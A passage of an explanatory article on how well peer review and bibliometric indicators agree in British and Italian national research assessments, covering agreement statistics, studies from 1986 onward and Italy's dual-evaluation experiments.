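# Agreement between peer review and bibliometric indicators in research assessment

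## What is compared, and how agreement is measured

Research assessment is the grading of finished research, usually by a public body and often at the scale of whole universities. The two main methods are peer review and bibliometric indicators. In peer review, experts read the work and judge its content. (This is separate from the peer review that journals arrange before they publish a paper.) Bibliometric indicators are numbers computed from publication records, such as how many later papers cite an article, or how many citations the articles in its journal receive on average. Peer review takes up a great deal of academics' time, while indicators take little work to compute once the database exists, so people keep asking whether indicators could replace expert review. One way to find out is to grade the same work by both methods and see how far the results agree, as Britain and Italy have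 done on a large scale.

### Why states grade research

Governments began to tie university funding to research performance in the 1980s. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo, 2020) lists the usual reasons: to steer public money towards better research, to let institutions compare themselves with each other, and to account to taxpayers for what the money bought. Britain held its first assessment exercise in 1986, when the University Grants Committee wanted a more transparent way to divide a shrinking budget. The official purposes of REF 2021 still included setting "reputational yardsticks" for universities, but the next round has replaced that phrase with insight into the "health of research".

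The grades determine enough funding that universities care about every one. In England in 2017–18, the state funding council distributed £685 million based on graded research outputs. Traag and Waltman (2019), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, calculated that this came to about £10,000 a year for each output with the top grade and £2,000 for each output one grade lower. For the coming round, REF 2029's *Guidance on Submissions* (2025) puts the funding at stake across the United Kingdom at around £2 billion a year.

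Funding depends on the total amount of highly graded work a university produces, whereas reputation depends on the proportion of its work that is highly graded. A big university therefore earns more than a small one of equal quality. A set of indicators could reproduce the totals well but the proportions badly, or vice versa.

### The British and Italian exercises

Britain's national assessment was called the Research Assessment Exercise (RAE) until 2008 and has been the Research Excellence Framework (REF) since 2014. Universities submit their work by field, in "units of assessment". There were 36 units in 2014 and have been 34 since. In 2021, 157 institutions made 1,878 submissions, covering the equivalent of 76,132 full-time staff. A panel of experts grades the submissions in each field. The REF 2021 panels had 900 academics and 220 people who use research in their work.

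Panels grade each research output, usually a journal article but sometimes a book or a performance, on its originality, significance and rigour. In REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions*, four-star work is "world-leading", three-star work is "internationally excellent" but short of the highest standards, two-star work is recognised internationally, and one-star work is recognised nationally. Work that falls below one star or does not meet the REF's definition of research is unclassified. Outputs counted for 65% of the overall result in 2014 and 60% in 2021, and will count for 55% in 2029. The rest comes from the research's effects outside universities and the environment in which people carry it out, and comparisons with indicators mostly exclude these parts.

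The REF publishes a quality profile for each submission, showing the percentage rated four-star, three-star and so on, but no grades for individual papers. Outside researchers have therefore had to compare indicators with the results of whole departments. Only an official study with access to the confidential scores could make the comparison paper by paper.

Italy started later, in 2006, with the VTR, which covered 2001–2003. The VQR (Valutazione della Qualità della Ricerca, "evaluation of research quality"), run by the government agency ANVUR, has covered successive periods since 2004. According to the Research on Research Institute, public universities and research institutes must take part, while private ones may volunteer. For 2011–2014, Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo count 118,036 outputs from 52,677 researchers. Each university researcher submitted two outputs and each scientist at a public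 research organisation three, choosing what they considered their best work. The latest round covers 2020–2024, and ANVUR (2026) has issued its final report. In 2009, the results determined the allocation of 2.2% of state university funding. According to the University for Foreigners of Perugia's *research quality assessment*, they now determine about 80% of a merit-based share that is itself about 30% of the main university fund, or roughly a quarter of the fund.

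The Italian criteria are similar to the British ones. In the 2020–2024 round, as Bolognesi describes it, two reviewers independently score each paper from 1 to 10 for originality, methodology and impact. The panel then places the paper in one of five classes and is responsible for the decision. ANVUR (2024) gives the classes scores of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, from exceptional work down to work of little relevance.

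Italy's first VQR defined its grades by rank. "Excellent" meant the top 20%, and the lowest grade the bottom half, of a scale of values that the ministry said the international scientific community shares. In *Do they agree?*, Baccini and De Nicolao (2016), two Italian critics of the exercise, call that scale operationally meaningless, and it is hard to see how a reviewer could determine a paper's place on it. Italy also mixed peer review with bibliometrics. In the sciences, the 2004–2010 and 2011–2014 rounds graded many articles with an algorithm based on citations and journal indicators. Reviewers often saw the indicators too, a practice called informed peer review.

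### What the indicators can and cannot show

The simplest indicator is the citation count, the number of later publications that cite a paper. A paper with hundreds of citations has almost certainly affected what other researchers did next, but the count doesn't show why they cited it. In *The Metric Tide* (2015), a statistical report for an official review of metrics, the Higher Education Funding Council for England (HEFCE) found that among outputs published in 2008, the 260 unclassified ones averaged 40.8 citations, while three-star work averaged 26.8. HEFCE notes that people also cite work to criticise it, and that panels left some outputs unclassified for reasons unrelated to quality, for instance because they decided that the submitting author had not really contributed. The most cited unclassified output and the most cited four-star output both have exactly 2,264 citations, so they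 are quite possibly the same paper, submitted by two of its authors and judged differently each time.

Raw citation counts also rise with a paper's age and are higher in some fields than in others. Field-normalised citations correct for both by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year, so a score of 2 is twice the average. The score depends on where the boundaries between fields are drawn. Traag and Waltman sort papers into about 4,000 small fields, which an algorithm builds from citation links. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo use the much broader subject categories of Web of Science, a citation database. A paper on a rarely cited topic in a highly cited discipline can be above average for its small field but below average for its broad category. Averages are also less reliable when a few papers receive most of the citations. In HEFCE's data the median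 normalised score was 1.5, the mean was 3.2 and the highest was 451.7.

A citation percentile avoids the problem of extreme values because it uses only a paper's rank within its field and year, such as top 1%, top 10% or top half. The usual summary for a university is the share of its papers in the top 10%. Traag and Waltman chose this measure partly because it resembles the REF's share of four-star outputs. Its drawback is that a paper just above the threshold counts fully, while one just below it doesn't count at all.

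Journal indicators describe the journal in which a paper appeared. The best known is the impact factor, roughly the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive in a year. HEFCE used two refinements. Source-normalised impact per paper (SNIP) adjusts for differences in citation rates between fields, and SCImago Journal Rank (SJR) gives more weight to citations from important journals. A journal indicator is available on the day a paper is published, before the paper has had time to be cited. It also carries some information about quality, since the journal's editors and reviewers chose the paper over others. But every article in the same journal and year gets the same value, regardless of its quality.

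All of these indicators depend on a database that covers the work. HEFCE could link 99% of outputs in Clinical Medicine to indicator data, but only 17% in Classics. Of the REF's three criteria, citations bear most directly on significance, and a citation count cannot distinguish a rigorous paper from a careless one that appeared first.

### Correlation, precision and sensitivity

Studies of agreement mostly report correlations. Since nobody can assume that a two-star paper is half as good as a four-star one, HEFCE used a rank correlation, Spearman's coefficient. The analyst puts the papers in order of citations, puts them in order again by grade, and measures how closely the two orders match. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. When there are no ties, the formula is

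ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a paper's two ranks and n is the number of papers. With only five grades for thousands of papers there are ties everywhere, and the analyst gives tied papers their average rank and computes an ordinary correlation on the ranks.

Correlation can miss errors in the size of the differences between universities. If an indicator put every university in the right order but halved the gap between the best and the worst, the rank correlation would be a perfect 1, but the funding could still be badly wrong. There is also no standard for what counts as a high correlation. Traag and Waltman found that researchers disagreed about whether correlations of about 0.7 showed that metrics were adequate for research assessment.

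A more concrete approach for single papers is to use the indicator to predict which ones the panel gave four stars, then count the hits and misses. HEFCE did this with 21,060 outputs published in 2008. It set the cut-off at 41 citations to select about as many papers as the panels had given four stars.

| | Four-star | Not four-star | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 41 citations | 2,495 | 2,435 | 4,930 |
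| Fewer than 41 citations | 2,545 | 13,585 | 16,130 |
| Total | 5,040 | 16,020 | 21,060 |

Precision, the share of papers predicted to be four-star that the panel also graded four-star, is 50.6% (2,495 of 4,930). Sensitivity, the share of the panel's four-star papers that the rule identifies, is 49.5% (2,495 of 5,040). The two are nearly equal only because of how HEFCE set the cut-off. A lower cut-off would include more of the four-star papers, but also more of the others.

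So the citation rule misses half of the four-star papers, and half of its picks are not four-star. Yet it can look rather good when judged by overall agreement. The rule and the panel agree on 2,495 four-star papers and 13,585 others, which together make up 76.4% of all papers.

A rule that never predicted four stars would agree with the panels on 16,020 of the 21,060 papers, or 76.1%, because most papers are not four-star. Predictions based on citation counts agree with the panels on only 60 more.

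### Kappa, and how to read it

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to take out the agreement that comes for free:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their usual share of high and low grades but assigned them independently. Here the panels gave four stars to 23.9% of papers, and the citation rule picked out 23.4%. They would agree by chance that a paper has four stars 5.6% of the time (23.9% × 23.4%) and that it falls below four stars 58.3% of the time (76.1% × 76.6%), for a total of 63.9%. Observed agreement is 12.5 points higher, out of a possible 36.1, so kappa is about 0.35. (The kappas for the British data are calculated here, not by HEFCE, from HEFCE's published counts.) The rule that never predicts four stars has a kappa of exactly 0 because its agreement with the panels is no higher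 than chance.

HEFCE repeated the exercise with easier targets, and its counts show how far a percentage can mislead.

| Prediction | Cut-off | Precision | Precision of a random pick | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-star | 41 citations | 50.6% | 23.9% | 0.35 |
| Three-star or better | 7 citations | 81.5% | 75.6% | 0.23 |
| Two-star or better | 1 citation | 96.8% | 96.3% | 0.07 |

Precision rises to nearly 97% as the prediction becomes less informative. In the last row, the citation rule's precision is half a percentage point higher than that of choosing papers at random. Some of the fall in kappa is an artefact, because kappa is hard to raise when nearly every paper belongs to one class. For the same reason, kappas from samples with very different mixes of grades are hard to compare.

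Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement as equally bad. With an ordered scale that seems wrong, since a one-class difference between two graders is minor and a split between the top and bottom class is not. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted chance disagreement)

If every disagreement has a penalty of 1, this reduces to the simple formula. For the four Italian classes, ANVUR used linear weights, with penalties of 0.33, 0.67 and 1 for a gap of one, two or three classes. It also used its own set, which Baccini and De Nicolao give as 0.5, 0.8 and 1. They find this second set counter-intuitive because each further step adds less to the penalty than the one before. The two sets give different kappas for the same data, so a weighted kappa means little without its weights.

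Whether a kappa of 0.35 counts as good agreement depends on which guideline a researcher uses. Of the five published guidelines that Baccini and De Nicolao collected, Landis and Koch (1977) and Altman (1991) label it "fair", Fleiss and colleagues (2003) "poor", and George and Mallery (2003) and Stemler and Tsai (2008) "unacceptable". Labels for 0.55 also vary, and include "moderate", "acceptable" and "poor". These labels are conventions that don't follow from any theorem, so an agency and its critics can describe the same value in opposite ways.

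Statistical significance doesn't show how strong the agreement is either. It indicates only that a kappa or correlation is probably not zero, and in a sample of thousands almost any value passes that test. In HEFCE's data, even the correlation of −0.017 between grades and article downloads was significant.

### No third yardstick

Precision and sensitivity come from settings where people eventually learn the truth, such as whether a patient had a disease. Nobody ever learns which 2008 papers were truly world-leading, so when HEFCE calls a prediction "correct", it means that the panel gave the same grade. The 2,435 papers with many citations and fewer than four stars may be popular work that experts rightly marked down, or important work that the panels underrated. The table would be the same in either case, and no choice of statistic can tell the two apart.

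If we instead treat the 41-citation line as the truth and the panels as the predictor, peer review has a precision of 49.5% and a sensitivity of 50.6%. Kappa does not change, because its calculation does not depend on which grader we assume is right.

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between fields. Traag and Waltman found that panels in Clinical Medicine awarded 0.57 four-star grades for every paper in the top 10% by citations, against 1.18 in Mathematical Sciences. They take this as a sign that some fields set a stricter standard for four stars. Another explanation may be that citations are a worse guide to quality in mathematics than in medicine. The panels have seen a need for more consistency, and REF 2029 (2026) announced in November that all four main panels had agreed on shared quality definitions for the first time.

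Peer review is often treated as the gold standard in these studies, mainly because it is what the indicators would replace. But Traag and Waltman point out that a second set of experts reviewing the same papers would not have produced identical results. The REF 2029 rules (2025) also allow for differing grades, since a university may submit one output in two fields and the output may get a different grade in each.

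Agreement between the two measures is not proof of quality. Reviewers in an informed peer review see the citation figures, which may account for some of the agreement. Even without the figures, reviewers can usually see the journal's name, which may also influence them. Reviewers and citing authors also belong to the same profession, so if the profession overrates a fashionable topic, review scores and citation counts will both be too high.

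Researchers can judge agreement between peer review and metrics against how well experts agree with each other. A kappa of 0.35 between a panel and a citation count is as high as anyone could reasonably expect if two panels working separately would also reach only 0.35, but it is poor if they would reach 0.8. In 2019, Traag and Waltman could find no figure for agreement between experts in the REF, because neither HEFCE nor anyone else had measured it.

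## Early comparisons of departments and universities in Britain and Italy, 1986–2011

In the first British exercise, in 1986, the funders placed each university's work in a field in one of four categories, from "outstanding" to "below average". Researchers had no grades for individual papers, so they compared indicators with these ratings. Crewe (1988) compared the politics ratings with simple publication counts and found "a close but far from perfect relationship". In the same year, Carpenter and colleagues compared the physics and chemistry ratings with an influence score, a citation count that gives more weight to citations from important journals.

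Similar studies followed nearly every later exercise, and Traag and Waltman have put the studies' results on a common scale. Oppenheim studied one field after another, later with Norris. Smith and colleagues studied psychology, and Kelly and Burrows studied sociology. *Citation Counts* (Mahdi, D'Este and Neely, 2008) covered every field in the 2001 exercise. The table gives a selection.

| Study | Exercise | Field | Indicator | Correlation with ratings |
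|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues (1988) | 1986 | Physics; chemistry | Total influence | 0.63; 0.77 |
| Carpenter and colleagues (1988) | 1986 | Physics; chemistry | Average influence per paper | 0.22; 0.34 |
| Oppenheim (1995) | 1992 | Library and information management | Citations, total and per head | 0.7–0.8 |
| Oppenheim (1997) | 1992 | Anatomy, archaeology, genetics | Citations, total and per head | 0.7–0.8, but 0.5 per head in anatomy |
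| Smith and colleagues (2002) | 1996, 2001 | Psychology | Average citations | 0.9 |
| Mahdi and colleagues | 2001 | All fields | Average citations per paper | 0.7–0.8 in a number of fields, including chemistry and psychology |
| Norris and Oppenheim (2010) | 2008 | Pharmacy; library and information science; anthropology | Total citations and h-index | 0.7; 0.4; negative |
| Kelly and Burrows (2011) | 2008 | Sociology | Share of papers in top journals | 0.91 |

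(A department's h-index is the largest number h for which it has h papers with at least h citations each.)

In fields that suit citation analysis, most correlations between the two measures are near 0.6 or 0.7. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.7 means that they rank about one pair of departments in four in opposite orders, compared with one in seven at 0.9. Whether one in four is tolerable depends on what the ratings are for and on how many pairs a second panel would have reversed. Nobody knew that second number, and researchers therefore drew different conclusions from similar correlations. Thomas and Watkins (1998) found a correlation of 0.68 for business studies with a journal-based score and thought it high enough for metrics to be used, while Mahdi and colleagues found 0.7 to 0.8 in the fields with stronger agreement and thought it too low.

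The correlation also depends considerably on the choice of indicator. For biological sciences in the 2001 exercise, Mahdi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 with average citations per paper, while Adams, Gurney and Jackson (2008) found about 0.5 with field-normalised citations. Kelly and Burrows's correlation of 0.91 for sociology used a journal indicator; a citation indicator for the same field and exercise gives a correlation about half as large. One possible reason is that panel members could see the journal's name on every paper they graded, and it may have influenced their grades.

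Norris and Oppenheim multiplied the panels' average scores by the number of staff and compared the product with total citations and the h-index. In anthropology, the product was negatively correlated with both measures, even though all three usually increase with department size.

### Why totals agree so well

Carpenter and colleagues' two results for physics, 0.63 and 0.22, come from the same departments and ratings and differ only because one uses total influence and the other uses influence per paper. It isn't clear whether the 1986 ratings favoured large departments, though larger institutions tended to do better in the British exercises. From 2008 the published profiles gave the percentage of work at each grade, so researchers could separate quality from volume.

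In *Comparison of a citation-based indicator and peer review* (2013), Mryglod, Kenna and colleagues measured peer review by the average grade of a department's outputs in the 2008 RAE. They weighted the grades by the funding formula of the time, which counted four-star work seven times as much as two-star work, and three-star work three times as much as two-star work. Their citation measure was the average field-normalised citation score of the papers the department had submitted. They correlated the two averages, then multiplied both by the number of researchers and correlated the totals. The same group had tried the method on biology in *Absolute and specific measures of research group excellence* (2012).

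| Field | Departments | Averages | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 44 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Chemistry | 29 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Physics | 41 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Mechanical engineering | 30 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Geography and environmental studies | 41 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 39 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| History | 79 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The right-hand column looks like a triumph for citations, but much of it would be there if citations and quality had nothing to do with each other. Call a department's average grade x, its average citation score y and its number of staff n. Suppose that x, y and n are all independent. The covariance of the totals xn and yn is then

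mean of x × mean of y × variance of n,

which is above zero whenever departments differ in size. Multiplying by n has put the same number into both measures, and the correlation picks it up. If x and y are equally spread out relative to their means, the correlation of the totals is

r = c / (a + c + ac),

where a is the variance of x divided by its squared mean, and c is the same ratio for n. The more the sizes vary compared with the averages, the higher r climbs.

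Suppose that the standard deviation of both averages is 20% of their mean, and that of department size is 60%. Then a is 0.04, c is 0.36 and r is 0.87, even though x and y are unrelated by assumption. Mryglod and colleagues report almost exactly this correlation for sociology and history. Traag and Waltman showed the same effect by simulation. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated x and y, multiplied each pair by a size from a distribution with many small values and a few very large ones, and found that the totals could correlate at 0.7 to 0.8. The statistician Karl Pearson had raised related concerns in 1896.

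Two history departments show how staff numbers affect totals. In 2008 the Open University and the University of Glamorgan had nearly equal average scores, about 34 on the weighted scale, but the Open University had 20.6 staff and Glamorgan had 6. Multiplying average score by staff gives totals of about 700 and 204. Glamorgan would have the higher citation total only if its researchers' average citation score were more than three times that of the Open University's researchers.

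Mryglod and colleagues see multiplying both averages by department size as a correction. In a plain correlation of averages, a department of six people counts as much as one of sixty, even though the averages of small departments are noisy. This is a problem, but an analyst can give small departments less weight without multiplying both variables by size.

Their better argument is that English funding does follow totals, so an indicator would have to reproduce totals. They therefore suggest that citations might be a cheaper way to allocate funding to large departments in the natural sciences, but shouldn't be used to rank departments and would be much less reliable in the social sciences and humanities. They add that a small error can move a lot of money. But a funding council already knows how many staff a department has, so it needs citations only for the information they add to headcount,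 and a correlation of 0.96 between totals gives very little idea of how much they add.

Later figures show the same gap. For mathematics in the 2014 REF, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the number of four-star outputs and the number of highly cited papers, but only 0.39 between the percentages. A correlation of 0.39 would put more than a third of department pairs in the wrong order. Harzing (2017) found a correlation of 0.97 using total citations across all fields for whole universities. Because of such figures, Traag and Waltman instead measured the percentage by which each institution's result would change, which multiplying by size cannot improve.

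### The plan to replace the panels

The British government moved towards metrics before this was settled. In 2004 it had wanted only to use the 2008 RAE to test metrics against peer review, according to the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills. With the March 2006 Budget, the Treasury published its next steps for the *Science and Innovation Investment Framework 2004-2014*, which set out the government's "firm presumption" that after 2008 a "mainly metrics-based" system would assess quality and allocate the research grant. That grant was due to reach £1.45 billion in England by 2007–08. Lucy Hodges reported in *The Independent* that nobody had told even the education department. Supporters of metrics were delighted. *Online, Continuous, Metrics-Based Research Assessment*, a long-standing advocate's commentary on the announcement, called the RAE "wasteful" and "time-consuming".

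The first proposal, in a consultation that opened in June 2006, offered five funding models. All were based on research income rather than citations, so two decades of citation studies had little bearing on them. Part of that income comes from research councils, which choose projects by peer review, so the models would have replaced expert judgment of results with expert judgment of project proposals. In August the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, responded to the education department in *DfES* (2006). It agreed that the system needed review and that data collection could be simpler, but did not think it sensible to drop the panels.

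By the end of the year the government had partly retreated. Chemistry World reported that the 2008 RAE would go ahead with its panels. Metrics would then be tried out in science subjects in 2009 and affect funding from 2010–11, while other subjects would have a "light-touch" peer review. HEFCE had to work out which metrics to use.

Its answer came from a trial with 22 universities and institutes, described in HEFCE's *Report on the pilot exercise to develop bibliometric indicators* (2009). The trial covered 35 of the 67 fields in the 2008 RAE, those in which at least one of the two big citation databases, Web of Science and Scopus, contained 40% or more of the research outputs. HEFCE counted citations up to 2007 for papers published from 2001 to 2006, normalised them by field, year and type of document, and tried three ways of deciding which papers belonged to a department:

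- every paper in the database that carried the university's address;
- every paper by the staff whom the university had submitted to the RAE;
- the six most cited papers by each of those staff.

In principle, using addresses required no work from the universities. But the databases sort papers into subjects by journal, and those subjects match university departments poorly. A chemist's paper in a physics journal would count for physics. Using lists of staff solved this problem but created a great deal of work. Many universities could not find everything their researchers had published, some kept part of the records on paper, and large ones had trouble telling apart authors with the same name.

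HEFCE concluded that bibliometrics were "not sufficiently robust at this stage" to replace expert review or to feed a funding formula, but it saw considerable scope for giving citation data to the experts. Robustness varied by field, which HEFCE linked to coverage. If a database holds only a small part of a field's work, its citations don't represent the field. The pilot had counted only journal articles and reviews, leaving out books and conference papers. HEFCE's objection was narrower than the Royal Society's. Better databases could fix coverage, and HEFCE left room for that by saying "at this stage".

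### Italy's first exercise

Unlike their British colleagues, researchers who studied Italy's VTR could obtain the grade of every paper. The exercise covered work from 2001 to 2003 and relied entirely on peer review. Universities could submit one item for every four researchers and chose those they thought were their best. At least two referees read each item and judged its quality, importance, originality and international standing. A panel then gave it one of four grades: excellent (1 point), good (0.8), acceptable (0.6) or limited (0.2). The exercise used 6,661 referees and took 18 months to assess about 17,300 items, at a direct cost of €3.55 million.

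A university's rating in a field was its average number of points per item, so size did not inflate it. Rome "Tor Vergata" submitted 23 items in mathematics and computer science, of which 17 were judged excellent, 5 good and 1 acceptable, for a rating of 0.939. The University of Sannio submitted one item, which was judged excellent, and came joint first in the country.

Franceschet and Costantini (2011), in *The first Italian research assessment exercise*, compared the grades with citations up to June 2006 in ten fields. For single papers, the rank correlation ranged from 0.19 in industrial engineering to 0.40 in physics. Citations could distinguish the best papers from the worst. In biology, a randomly chosen excellent paper had more citations than a randomly chosen limited one 88% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen good one 68% of the time. In four of the ten fields, citations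 performed at or below chance in distinguishing acceptable papers from limited ones. There were few limited papers to compare, since universities had submitted their best work.

For institutions with at least ten submissions, Franceschet and Costantini correlated the average grade with average citations and mostly found higher correlations than for single papers, up to 0.81 in physics. Averaging partly cancels the errors for single papers, so correlations can rise even when the scores are not multiplied by institution size. Journal impact factor did about as well as citations overall, but its results varied widely by field. In chemistry its correlation with grades was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for citations, while in physics it was 0.29, compared with 0.81.

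Franceschet and Costantini regarded the agreement with citations as genuine because most of the citations came after the referees had finished. But the referees had access to the journals' impact factors. If a famous journal raises a paper's grade and also brings it readers, grades and citations will rise together even when the referee has not recognised any quality in the paper itself. Franceschet and Costantini recommended combining indicators with expert review in later exercises, mainly because of cost, since indicators would let Italy assess far more than one paper for every four researchers. They still thought that only human judgment could fully assess a paper's quality.

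### Submitted papers and whole output

Abramo, D'Angelo and Di Costa (2011), in *National research assessment exercises*, were much more critical of the VTR. They ranked universities in eight scientific fields by the number of highly cited papers per researcher, counting those in the top 10% of Italian papers in the field. The ranking used all 84,289 papers the universities had published in Web of Science, of which the VTR referees had seen less than 9%.

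Universities' positions in the VTR and citation rankings differed by an average of 20 to 31 percentile points, depending on the field. When Abramo and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters, 45% of universities changed quarter in agricultural and veterinary sciences and 80% in earth sciences. In both earth sciences and medicine, the university that came first in the VTR came last by citations.

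Abramo and colleagues concluded that there were "very strong doubts" about whether the VTR had identified excellent universities. Their figures look different when compared with those of Franceschet and Costantini, who used the same peer review grades.

| Field | VTR rating and citations of submitted papers (Franceschet and Costantini) | VTR rating and highly cited papers per researcher, all output (Abramo and colleagues) |
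|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Earth sciences | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Biology | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Chemistry | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Industrial and information engineering | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Medicine | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Agricultural and veterinary sciences | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Agreement is higher in every field when both methods cover the same papers. In physics and earth sciences, nearly all of the disagreement seems to come from work the referees never saw. The comparison is rough, because Franceschet and Costantini left out institutions with few submissions and did not normalise citations within each field. Still, it suggests that much of the disagreement Abramo and colleagues attribute to peer review comes from the rule about submissions. A university with a few brilliant physicists and many unproductive ones could do very well in the VTR and badly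 on output per head. Universities also chose poorly which papers to submit. In agricultural and veterinary sciences, nearly 30% of their submissions fell below the field's median on a bibliometric measure.

Abramo and colleagues point out that cost links the two problems, since no country can afford to have experts read everything. But they count every difference between the rankings as an error of the VTR because they assume that peer review and citations are equivalent for single papers. This assumption is hard to accept when the correlations at that level are 0.19 to 0.40.

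In *National peer-review research assessment exercises for the hard sciences*, Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2013) ranked universities from north to south, by the wealth of their region and in other ways that cost nothing, and compared each ranking with one based on citations per researcher. The VTR matched the citation ranking no better than these lists did, and they concluded that Italy could have saved the money it spent on the VTR. Northern universities may well produce more per head, but the VTR's designers set out to find excellent work, not to measure productivity, so its failure to measure productivity is weak evidence that the referees judged badly.

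### Reviewers against later citations

Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019), in *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, tested whether the VTR referees or early citations had better predicted how often papers would eventually be cited. They counted citations to 7,276 VTR papers in the sciences, excluding medicine, up to January 2018, at least 14 years after publication. They ranked each paper against all papers worldwide from the same subject and year and converted the rank into a VTR grade, with the top 20% graded excellent, the next 20% good, and so on.

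The rival prediction was a score of the form

b₀ + b₁ × (journal's impact factor ÷ subject average) + b₂ × (early citations ÷ subject average),

with citations counted one, two or three years after publication. Abramo and colleagues turned this into the same four grades. Agreement with the long-run grade, as a weighted kappa with linear weights, was 0.17 for the referees. For the citation score it was 0.35 after one year, 0.47 after two and 0.55 after three. The citation score won in all eight fields. The referees did best in physics, with 0.25, and in agricultural and veterinary sciences they were barely above chance, at 0.08.

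The referees gave the lowest grade, "limited", to fewer papers that ended up in the top class than the one-year citation score did (41 against 182), but only because they rarely used that grade. Such papers made up 24% of the 174 that the referees rated limited, compared with 18% of the 1,004 that the citation score did. The referees also overrated some weakly cited papers, and Abramo and colleagues found that this happened more often when the journal had a high impact factor.

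The comparison favored the early citation score, however, because the outcome was also measured in citations. A citation that a paper received in its second year counted toward both the early score and the 2018 total, so the two would overlap even if early citations could not predict later ones. Abramo and colleagues also took the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ from earlier work that had chosen them to predict future citations as well as possible, but nobody adjusted the referees' grades in this way. Anything that distorts early citation counts, such as a famous author or a badly drawn subject category, is likely to distort later counts too.

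Nobody had asked the referees to forecast citations. If the benchmark had been the grades of a second group of referees, the first group would have had the built-in advantage, and early citations might well have been the worse predictor.

*The role of non-scientific factors vis-à-vis the quality of publications* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2024) later addressed one of these objections by using regression on 6,446 of the articles to estimate how much each grade should count. Features such as the authors' usual citation rate, the journal's impact factor, the article's length and the age of its references explained 24.8% of the variation in long-run citations (on a logarithmic scale). Adding the referees' grades raised this to 26.0%, while adding early citations instead raised it to 48.5%. Articles graded excellent later had roughly 30% more citations than good ones with the same features,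 but acceptable and limited articles did not differ reliably from good ones.

So poorly scaled grades do not explain the referees' weak performance. The overlap between early and total citations remains a problem. It is also questionable to count the journal's impact factor as a "non-scientific" feature, since it partly reflects the judgment of the journal's own reviewers. Once the regression controls for impact factor, the estimated contribution of the VTR referees includes only what they saw that the journal's reviewers had missed.

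Abramo and colleagues assume that peer review measures quality competently and that citations measure impact, and they argue that governments should pay for impact. On that assumption, the weaker the link between the two measures, the more it matters which one a funder uses. A weak link cannot show which papers were better, because the study's only measure of quality is the referees' own judgment.

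## Italy's experiments in grading the same articles by both methods, 2011–2017

The VQR for 2004–2010 was far larger than the VTR. It asked for three outputs from every university researcher and six from researchers elsewhere, and the journal articles in the sciences and economics alone came to 99,005. An algorithm graded most of these articles, and reviewers graded the rest. ANVUR then added the two kinds of score together and called this a dual system of evaluation. It used the system again for 2011–2014, and each time it tested the system by grading a sample of articles by both methods.

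### Why the two methods had to agree

A department's result was the average score of everything it had submitted, whether reviewers or the algorithm had scored it. If reviewers are stricter than the algorithm, a department scores lower the more of its work goes to review. For example, if reviewers give 0.1 points less than the algorithm for work of equal merit, a department with 60% of its work under review scores 0.05 points below an equally good department with 10%.

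Fields differed in how much work went to reviewers. Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao (2020), in *On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review*, report that the share of articles the algorithm could not grade ranged from 0.9% to 26.5% across fields in the first VQR, and from 0.1% to 19.2% in the second. Reviewers gave lower scores on average, and fields with more reviewed work tended to have lower results. Reviewers may have been stricter, or some of the books, book chapters and articles in unindexed journals, which always went to reviewers, may have been weaker. Baccini and De Nicolao think nobody can separate the two explanations, so a reader comparing two departments cannot know whether the higher score reflects better research or less peer review.

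The dual system depended mainly on the two methods giving equal scores on average. Random disagreement would do less harm than one method being consistently stricter, because much of the randomness cancels out in a large department's average. ANVUR's headline measure, kappa, falls with either kind of disagreement, so a low kappa does not by itself prove that departments' totals were wrong. Traag, Malgarini and Sarlo later studied the same data at the level of institutions.

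### How the algorithm graded an article

The algorithm used the article's citations up to the end of 2011 and the impact factor of its journal. For each subject category and year, it divided the world's articles into four classes by citations: the top 20%, the next 20%, the next 10% and the bottom half. It divided the journals the same way by impact factor.

Each article then had a citation class and a journal class, and a four-by-four table combined the two into a grade: excellent (1 point), good (0.8), acceptable (0.5) or limited (0). An article in the top class on both counts was excellent. Some cells held no grade because the two classes conflicted, as when a heavily cited article appeared in a minor journal or a rarely cited one appeared in a prestigious journal. ANVUR called these cases inconclusive and sent them to two reviewers for informed peer review.

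Each field's panel drew up its own tables, and Baccini and De Nicolao count at least 48 of them. Even a single table for all fields would have favoured some over others. Suppose it rated articles excellent only if they were in the top 20% worldwide by both citations and impact factor. Then 4% of the world's articles in a field would qualify if the two measures were unrelated there, and 20% if they always went together. ANVUR knew about the problem, and in 2014 it published new scores that corrected for differences between the research fields within each broad area.

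The panel for economics and statistics ranked about 2,000 journals in four classes instead of using the table. It gave every article the class of its journal, or one class higher if the article had at least five citations a year, so no article could be rated inconclusive.

In the 2011–2014 round, ANVUR used a different algorithm with five grades, worth 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 points. ANVUR still combined citations with a journal indicator and left conflicting cases to reviewers.

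### The two experiments

For the first experiment, ANVUR drew a random sample of 9,199 of the 99,005 articles, stratified to represent each field roughly in proportion to its size. Two members of the field's panel each chose a reviewer for every article, and the two reviewers' grades were combined into one final grade. The experiment ran during the assessment itself. Reviewers in the sciences were also receiving articles for which the algorithm had given an inconclusive result, so they could not tell which articles belonged to the experiment.

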